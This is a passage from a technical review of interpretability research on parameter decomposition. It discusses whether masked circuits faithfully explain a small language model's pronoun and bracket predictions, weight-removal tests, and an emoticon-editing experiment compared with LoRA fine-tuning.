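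The second pathway responds to the verb. It runs from "lost" through several verb-related subcomponents in the first MLP layer to a pair in the third. The first of these responds to verbs in context. In "I'd like to do something like this", its activations on the two verbs are 12.7 and 19.1, and its importance is 1 on both. On the second "like", which isn't a verb, its activation is 2.9 and its importance is 0. The other is important when the model is about to predict an object pronoun, among other cases. The automated label missed this pattern.

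The six-part graph has four subcomponents from the first pathway and the third-layer pair from the second. These match the most strongly connected parts of the larger graph almost exactly, so a direct fit can find the most important parts quickly, even though it misses most of the others. The same six subcomponents, at the same positions, also work on the related prompt "The lady lost her crown", where they predict "her" with a probability of 0.895 under direct masks. Under stochastic masks the probability falls to 0.275, so the result depends much more on the rest of the model than it did for "princess".

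The list of six has no query or key subcomponents. In the target model, a key and a query subcomponent that are active on almost every token direct attention from "lost" to "princess". Without any query or key subcomponents, all the attention scores are equal, so under direct masks the head divides its attention evenly among the three tokens. It still moves the right information because the fit kept a value subcomponent only at "princess". The small graph therefore predicts the pronoun by a mechanism that the target model doesn't use. This is a stronger objection to the small graph than the adversarial score because it doesn't depend on how strict the adversary should be.

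### The prince

For "The prince lost his crown", the target model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The fit with stochastic and adversarial masks kept 160 subcomponents, which gave "his" a probability of 1.000 under direct masks, 0.998 under stochastic masks and 0.383 under adversarial masks. Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess graph, 95 also appear in the prince graph at the same positions, including the verb pathway, but the ones that carry female gender don't. The difference between 150 and 160 means little, because the prince fit used a lower λ of 0.05.

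A direct fit again kept six subcomponents in two pathways. The four that run from "prince" to the output are less specific to gender than their counterparts for the princess, as they are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it. To test this, they ran the princess sentence with only the prince's six subcomponents switched on, and the model predicted "his".

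That test alone is weak, because it removes everything in the model that could have distinguished a princess from a prince. The earlier removal from the target model is more convincing, because removing a single subcomponent made "his" the top prediction even though the word "princess" was still present and nearly all of the model was intact. However, both results come from one pair of sentences, and a default to "his" after a royal title and "lost" may not hold for other verbs or nouns.

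### Rewarded for the right answer

Directly masked graphs often do better on a task than the target model, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a further sign of unfaithfulness. But the 150-part graph exceeds 0.586 by more than the six-part graph, so we can't use a high score to distinguish a good explanation from a bad one here.

The loss probably explains it. Cross-entropy, −ln P(her), is 0 when "her" has a probability of 1 and 0.53 when it has the target model's 0.586, so the fit rewards a masked model for being more confident than the original. KL divergence would penalise this overconfidence. A masked model that gives "her" 0.999 has a cross-entropy of 0.001, but its KL divergence from the target's prediction is at least 2.2, because it leaves almost no probability for the other words, which get 41 per cent in the target. The paper describes KL divergence as an alternative loss, but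 the pronoun graphs use cross-entropy, so they show what makes "her" likely and only partly show why the model is unsure.

The target model's own probability also limits the adversarial score. The adversary is allowed to leave every mask at 1, which restores the target model and gives "her" 0.586, so no graph can score above 0.586 against a perfect adversary. The score of 0.443 is about three-quarters of that limit, and the prince's 0.383 is about three-quarters of the corresponding limit of 0.512. These comparisons are approximate because the adversary in these experiments controls only some of the masks.

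However, the adversary took only four steps, both when the team fitted the masks and when it tested them. Its step size was 1, the full width of the range it searches, so the search was fast but coarse. The whole decomposition broke down under longer searches, and the 150-part graph might well too. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the graph doesn't yet capture all the relevant computation, and they don't try to interpret all of it.

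They argue that all 150 subcomponents probably play some role, since the fit would otherwise have removed them. This is reasonable, but that role may only be to protect against this particular adversary. Some of the 150 may carry the information that produces "her", while others only offset each other's effects on competing words.

### The charge against earlier circuits

Bushnaq and colleagues base their doubts about earlier circuits mainly on these results. In their paper, they say the problem probably affects any search that masks parts of a large network without an adversary, but in their announcement they say only that the results cast some doubt on most of these methods. The pronoun case supports the more cautious claim. It shows that a direct fit can produce a small, readable and misleading graph, but only in one small model with one kind of part. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't run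 an adversary on anyone else's circuits.

The best independent evidence comes from *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, which examined the pruning method of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. One of its tasks was also predicting a pronoun, "he" or "she", from a name earlier in the sentence. A head that attends strongly to the name in the original model attends evenly to every token in the pruned circuit. It works there only because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and very weakly to anything else. The six-part princess graph has much the same shortcut.

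In the post's nonsense task, the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 per cent accuracy, while about 10 nodes gave a similar loss on the real task.

In another test, the circuit had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The training prompts always paired a man with a woman, so choosing the pronoun that didn't fit the second name worked just as well. The original model doesn't rely on that shortcut, since it was right on 81 per cent of prompts with two names of the same gender. The post's author ran the search with 100 random seeds and kept the 77 circuits with a low enough loss. Many scored close to zero on same-gender prompts, as the shortcut would.

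Normalisation may be one cause. Removing most of a network makes its final vector shorter, and the last normalisation step rescales that vector to a fixed length. Suppose the original vector has length 10 and contributes 1 in the direction of the right word. Rescaling the vector to length 1 reduces that contribution to 0.1. If pruning shortens the vector to length 2 but leaves the contribution at 1, the rescaled contribution is 0.5. When the author fixed the scaling factors at their original values, circuits with the same loss were much larger. Six subcomponents out of several hundred could benefit in the same way, although the princess experiment didn't test this.

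A developer of parameter decomposition replied to the post that they had seen similar problems when pruning their own graphs, which they attributed to removing nodes whose effects cancel. They recommended stochastic or adversarial masks, and said these would also remove the need to fix the scaling factors.

These results don't apply equally to all earlier work. The weight-sparse circuits and the princess graph were both fitted with a loss that rewards the right answer, so a circuit can score better by being more confident than the full model. Caples and colleagues removed that incentive by training their masks on Gemma 9B to match the full model's logit difference, though latents that cancel each other could still produce the right difference. Bhaskar and colleagues replaced each removed edge with its activation on an altered prompt, and they checked how faithfully their circuits described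 the full model's behaviour. If the altered prompt were about a prince, the verb pathway would work almost normally even if the circuit excluded it. This method makes accidental shortcuts less likely, but it still tests only one combination of replacements for each prompt.

Whether the accusation is fair also depends on what researchers claim about a circuit. Six subcomponents are enough to predict "her", but the model uses others too. Faithfulness scores support only the claim that a circuit is enough for the prediction, so the accusation is fair when researchers go on to treat everything outside the circuit as irrelevant.

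A larger circuit is not always better, either. The weight-sparse post also scored circuits by how many of the model's 20 most important nodes they contained, measuring importance by removing one node at a time. Every circuit scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning. The author suspects that these nodes only keep the activations in their normal range. The author also switched from mean ablation to zero ablation because zero ablation gave smaller circuits, but later doubted that choice. The ordinary pronoun circuit needed about 100 nodes with mean ablation and about 10 with zero ablation. As with the princess, the size of the explanation depended heavily on how the experiment treated the parts outside it.

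No researcher who uses directly learned masks appears to have published a reply to Bushnaq and colleagues. The closest thing to a defence is a reader's comment under the weight-sparse post, about earlier studies in which masks made even random networks perform well on image tasks. The reader compared this to finding a usable screw by searching through enough oddly shaped pieces of metal, and argued that this wouldn't prove that examining a real screw reveals nothing about its purpose. The reader also thought the studies only restated the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a random network contains small subnetworks that can be trained well on their own. The post's author replied that those subnetworks still need training, whereas the masked random networks did not, and the reader accepted the correction.

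Researchers could test the charge on existing circuits. A circuit for a whole task comes with many prompts, so an adversary could use the same masks on all of them, as in VPD's evaluation, and would have little chance to exploit accidental interference. Similarly, sharing the adversary's masks across a few hundred sentences of the same form as the princess sentence, about queens, waitresses and aunts, would show whether the collapse below 0.0005 comes from a systematic gap in the six-part graph or from interference specific to one sentence.

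## Testing attributions by removing and editing weights

A masked model supports a claim about the target model only if the two work alike. Researchers can avoid relying on this assumption by changing the target model's own weights. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one subcomponent from those weights, the model's top prediction changed from "her" to "his".

If removing a subcomponent makes the prediction worse, the subcomponent matters, but this doesn't show what it does, because removing almost any heavily used part of a network causes some damage. Evidence about its function has to come from the kind of damage, or from an edit that has the effect we would expect if the subcomponent had the supposed function. The team tried both approaches on the 67-million-parameter model.

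### Attention to recent tokens

The head in the second layer that attends most to the previous token gives it about 60 per cent of its attention. The causal importances do little to explain this behaviour. One query subcomponent is important on 96.7 per cent of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8 per cent, so the gate leaves both on for almost every token. Each is also the largest subcomponent in its matrix, and its weights are spread over several heads.

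As with the linking verbs, the pair adds a term to a head's attention score that depends on both activations and on how strongly the two subcomponents match. The strength of the match varies with the distance between the two tokens, because the model encodes position by rotating the query and key vectors. In several heads, this pair's match is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Bushnaq and colleagues calculated this almost entirely from the weights, taking only the usual sign of each activation from data. This calculation predicts that the pair directs attention to recent tokens.

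Suppose a head can attend to ten tokens, and such a pair adds 3 to the previous token's score and nothing to the others. If the scores are otherwise all 0, the previous token gets 69 per cent of the attention with the pair and 10 per cent without it.

The team removed the living query subcomponents one at a time and measured the average attention at each distance over a set of prompts. Only the removal of the query subcomponent in this pair made a distinguishable difference. It sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly.

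This confirms that the query subcomponent matters for recent attention, but the comparison with the others is weak because most query subcomponents in this layer are important on only a fraction of tokens. If one moved half of the attention on 2 per cent of tokens, the average would change by only one percentage point. The query subcomponent for linking verbs, which attends to an earlier "it" or "there", could therefore have a large effect where it is needed and still not show up in this test.

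The query subcomponent also interacts with another key subcomponent, which is important on 16 per cent of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This second pair interacts most strongly at longer distances and seems to direct attention back to the last boundary in the text. Because removing the query subcomponent disrupts both pairs, the team also subtracted just the first pair's term from the attention scores. Attention to recent tokens disappeared in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong. This is better evidence of function because it tests the specific interaction predicted from the weights. However, the team shows the result on example prompts and gives no average effect.

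Neither test shows what information the attention moves. The team compared what the heads read and write and found about as much overlap as between random matrices, which they take as weak evidence that each head copies something different from the previous token. The tests also measure attention rather than next-token predictions, so they don't show how much the model's output depends on this pair.

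### Closing an angle bracket

Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues fitted masks to this prediction as they did for the pronouns, and the fit with stochastic and adversarial masks kept 158 subcomponents. The two strongest edges into ">" come from one MLP subcomponent in the third layer and one in the fourth. Information about the opening bracket reaches "v" through attention in the second, third and fourth layers.

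If the graph is right, removing either MLP subcomponent should lower the probability of ">", and attention at "v" should matter too. The table gives the results of removing these parts from the target model.

| Removed from the target model | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| Fourth-layer MLP subcomponent | 0.158 |
| Third-layer MLP subcomponent | 0.243 |
| Both MLP subcomponents | 0.046 |
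| Second-layer attention outputs at "v" | 0.015 |
| Third-layer attention outputs at "v" | 0.02 |
| Fourth-layer attention outputs at "v", except one | 0.498 |

Removing both MLP subcomponents has about the effect expected if they acted independently. A probability of 0.547 corresponds to odds of about 1.2 to 1. Removing the fourth-layer subcomponent divides these odds by 6.4, and removing the third-layer one divides them by 3.8. Independent effects would together divide the odds by about 24, and the actual figure is 25. Neither subcomponent seems to compensate for the loss of the other, so there is little sign of the self-repair that makes single removals misleading.

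The model's errors after a removal help show what the removed parts do, not just that they matter. Without the two MLP subcomponents, the model shifts probability to other delimiters, such as ")". It still seems to detect that a delimiter needs closing, but not that it is an angle bracket. Removing the third layer's attention outputs has a similar effect, raising the probability of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of "]" from 0.015 to 0.075, while that of ">" falls almost to zero. Both results support the claim that these parts help to identify the type of bracket.

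Removing the second layer's attention outputs instead makes the end-of-text token the model's top prediction, with a probability of only 0.056. This could mean that the model no longer tracks the open bracket at all, but the removal could also have disrupted its predictions in general.

A general breakdown is a real possibility, as the fourth layer shows. Removing one of its attention output subcomponents essentially destroys the prediction, although the rest of that layer's attention outputs hardly matter. Bushnaq and colleagues think this subcomponent mainly sets the typical size of activations that many later parts depend on. If so, removing it reveals almost nothing about brackets. The third layer has a similar subcomponent, and they checked that removing only the others still brought the probability of ">" below 0.001 in the graph under adversarial masks. They report no such check for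 the second layer, so 0.015 is strong evidence that the second layer's attention matters but weak evidence about what it does.

The team also checked one implication of the graph without removing anything. The query subcomponents that carry information to "v" don't seem to depend on the comma before it, which suggests that the model might predict a closing bracket straight after "u", where a person would probably expect a comma. The model's top prediction after "u" is indeed ">", with a probability of 0.119. As with the mistake that Caples and colleagues predicted in Gemma 9B, this evidence comes from the intact model, so it can't be an artefact of the masks, but it covers only one prompt.

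### The same removal under two kinds of mask

Bushnaq and colleagues also removed the second layer's attention outputs from the 158-part graph. The probability of ">" fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks, close to the 0.015 in the target model after the same removal, but stayed at about 1.000 under direct masks. A researcher who tested only under direct masks would wrongly conclude that the second layer's attention is irrelevant to this prediction, which the target model can't make without it.

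Direct masks can hide the effect of removing a component because they also turn off the parts that favour other tokens. Suppose the second layer's attention adds 4 to the score for ">", other important parts add 8, and parts outside the graph add 11 to the score for ")". If these are the only two candidates, the target model gives ">" a probability of 0.73, which falls to 0.05 without the second layer's attention. Under direct masks, the parts that favour ")" are off, so the score for ">" is 12 against 0, or 8 against 0 without the second layer's attention. Both give a probability that rounds to 1.000. The contribution of 4 affects the outcome only when ")" also has a high score, so an adversary can reveal the effect by turning the parts that favour ")" back on.

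The bracket result is more convincing than the low adversarial scores in the pronoun case because removing the weights from the target model gives an independent check, which agreed with the adversarial masks but not the direct masks. This agreement also partly addresses the worry that an adversary only exploits accidental interference, since the removal test involved no adversary.

But we shouldn't take the close match between 0.021 and 0.015 as a measure of accuracy, because adversarial masks lower the probability even when nothing else is removed, as they did for the princess. The team doesn't give the corresponding score for the bracket graph, so we can't tell how much of the fall to 0.021 came from the removal and how much from the adversarial masks.

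The fit with direct masks made a related mistake, leaving out an earlier step that the target model needs, though it was right about the parts nearest the output. It kept only 14 subcomponents, including the two MLP subcomponents whose removal hurt the target model. In this smaller graph, the team traces a pathway from the opening bracket, partly through the first layer's MLP, and then through the third layer's attention to "v", bypassing the second layer's attention. In the 158-part graph, the second layer's attention helps to trigger a third-layer query for an opening delimiter.

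### Rewriting an emoticon

Removing a part can show that the model needs it, and a successful edit can also show that a researcher understands the part well enough to change the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, by predicting "o" after an opening ":" or "=". Always predicting "o" after a colon would cause errors in ordinary text, so the edit has to depend on whether the model has recognised an emoticon.

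They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that are active on the first characters of emoticons and have little or no activation elsewhere, including on the same characters in other contexts. They chose one of them, whose automated label is "punctuation marks starting an emoticon". The team left its read direction V alone and replaced its write direction U, so that the subcomponent still responds to the same inputs but writes something else. The new weight matrix is

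W′ = W − (U + α u_o / ‖u_o‖) Vᵀ

where u_o is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score for "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The first part of the bracket cancels the old write direction, and the second part puts in the new one, −α u_o / ‖u_o‖.

The edit has a minus sign because this subcomponent's reading, V · x, is negative on emoticons. With α = 3, a reading of −4 makes the subcomponent write 12 units in the direction of "o". A reading of −0.1 makes it write 0.3 units, and at a reading of 0 the edit has no effect. The side effects therefore depend on how close the reading stays to 0 on ordinary text.

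The edit made the model predict "o" after the emoticon characters, as intended. To measure the side effects, the team calculated the KL divergence between the edited and original models separately for the 20 tokens on either side of each token where the subcomponent is important, and for all tokens in the wider dataset where it isn't important.

They compared the edit with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method that adds a trained low-rank matrix to a model's existing weights. They trained LoRAs for the same MLP matrix on either 10 or 947 examples, rewarding "o" after the emoticon characters and penalising changes to the other predictions. The LoRAs trained on 10 examples did better than the manual edit on the surrounding tokens but worse on the wider dataset. Those trained on 947 examples did better on both.

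Ordinary fine-tuning therefore works better than the edit when there are enough examples, but the edit needed no training and we can say what it changed. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest the edit could be useful where labelled examples are scarce. They say it was the first interpretable technique they tried, and they think a direction chosen to avoid disturbing the fourth layer would have fewer side effects.

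The LoRAs' training examples were tokens on which the chosen subcomponent is important, so the fine-tuning also relied on VPD to find the emoticons, which complicates the comparison. The success score averages the probability of "o" over tokens where this subcomponent is active, so an emoticon that the subcomponent misses doesn't count as a failure. Five other subcomponents are active on emoticons, so this one may miss some, and the result doesn't establish that the model now completes all emoticons with "o".

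Goodfire's *Paper Summary* goes further than the paper and claims that being able to make such edits "demonstrates that VPD identifies real computational machinery". The edit supports part of this claim by showing that the read direction picks out emoticons in the target model's activations precisely enough to control what the model predicts next. But the edit replaced the write direction, so its success doesn't depend on what the subcomponent originally wrote. Any other direction that separates emoticons from ordinary punctuation, such as a transcoder latent's encoder vector, might have worked just as well. Removing the subcomponent and checking whether the model gets worse at completing emoticons would test its original role, but the team doesn't report that experiment.

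The paper calls the example cherry-picked. The team chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that deal only with them. Editing one write direction is much less likely to be enough to change a behaviour such as closing brackets, where the graph for a single prediction has 158 subcomponents.
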